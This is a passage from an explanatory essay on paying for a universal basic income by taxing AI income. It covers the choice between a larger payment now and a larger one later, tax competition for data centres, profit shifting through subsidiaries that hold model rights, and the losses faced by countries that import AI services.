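The state may also have to choose between a larger UBI now and a larger one later. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, compare taxing autonomous AI systems to harvesting a natural resource. Someone who catches too many fish this year leaves too few to breed. Suppose machines worth 1,000 dollars earn 20 per cent a year, and their operators reinvest everything the state doesn't take. If the state takes all 200 dollars each year, the stock of machines never grows and the UBI stays at 200 dollars. If it takes half of each year's earnings, the UBI starts at 100 dollars, grows by 10 per cent a year and passes 200 dollars in the ninth year.

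Korinek and Lockwood find that the best tax rate depends on how much people prefer income now to income later. People who have just lost their wages may not be able to wait nine years.

### Keeping the income within reach

Owners can also avoid a tax by building their next data centre in another country, although a finished one is hard to move. A country that raised the share of AI income it captures from 14.5 to 33 per cent would still collect more revenue unless more than 56 per cent of that income left. But it could lose jobs and computing capacity well before that point. Nayebi warns that if countries compete for data centres with low taxes, governments may capture only a small share of AI income even as it grows.

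A company can move its profits abroad more easily than its machines. Suppose an AI company makes 100 dollars of profit from customers in a country that taxes profits at 33 per cent. It transfers the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a country with a 9 per cent tax, and pays the subsidiary 80 dollars to use the model. It now reports only 20 dollars of profit in the first country and pays 6.60 dollars of tax there instead of 33. The subsidiary pays 7.20 dollars of tax abroad. The first country's official tax rate is still 33 per cent, but it collects only 6.6 per cent of the original profit.

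That country could collect a withholding tax of a fifth of the 80 dollars before the money leaves, raising another 16 dollars. Tax treaties often limit such taxes, and officials must be able to recognise the payment. Nayebi therefore wants companies to report their domestic AI sales, cloud payments and fees for using models. A minimum tax rate that every country enforced would make shifting profits less attractive, but it wouldn't by itself bring the revenue back to the country where the customers live.

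This problem is harder for countries that import their AI. Suppose a bakery pays its bakers 60 dollars in wages, and they pay 20 per cent income tax, or 12 dollars. The bakery then replaces them with a 40-dollar AI service from abroad. Its profit rises by 20 dollars, and a 33 per cent tax on that raises 6.60 dollars. The state loses almost half of the 12 dollars it used to collect, just as the bakers need a UBI.

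A 20 per cent tax on the payment abroad would add $8 and bring the total to $14.60, more than before. But if few companies offer the service, the supplier can pass the tax on to the bakery by raising its price.

Growiec and colleagues point out that sending AI income abroad can make incomes within the importing country more equal, but only by making the country poorer.

The country where an AI company has its headquarters could instead capture the profits and pay its own citizens a UBI from money spent by customers elsewhere. Nayebi argues that the country collecting this money isn't the only one with a legitimate claim to it, because workers, users and suppliers in many countries help create the value. Countries could, for example, sign treaties to divide the tax revenue or set up international funds to pay some of it to people in other countries. Either would leave the headquarters country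 with less to spend on its own UBI.
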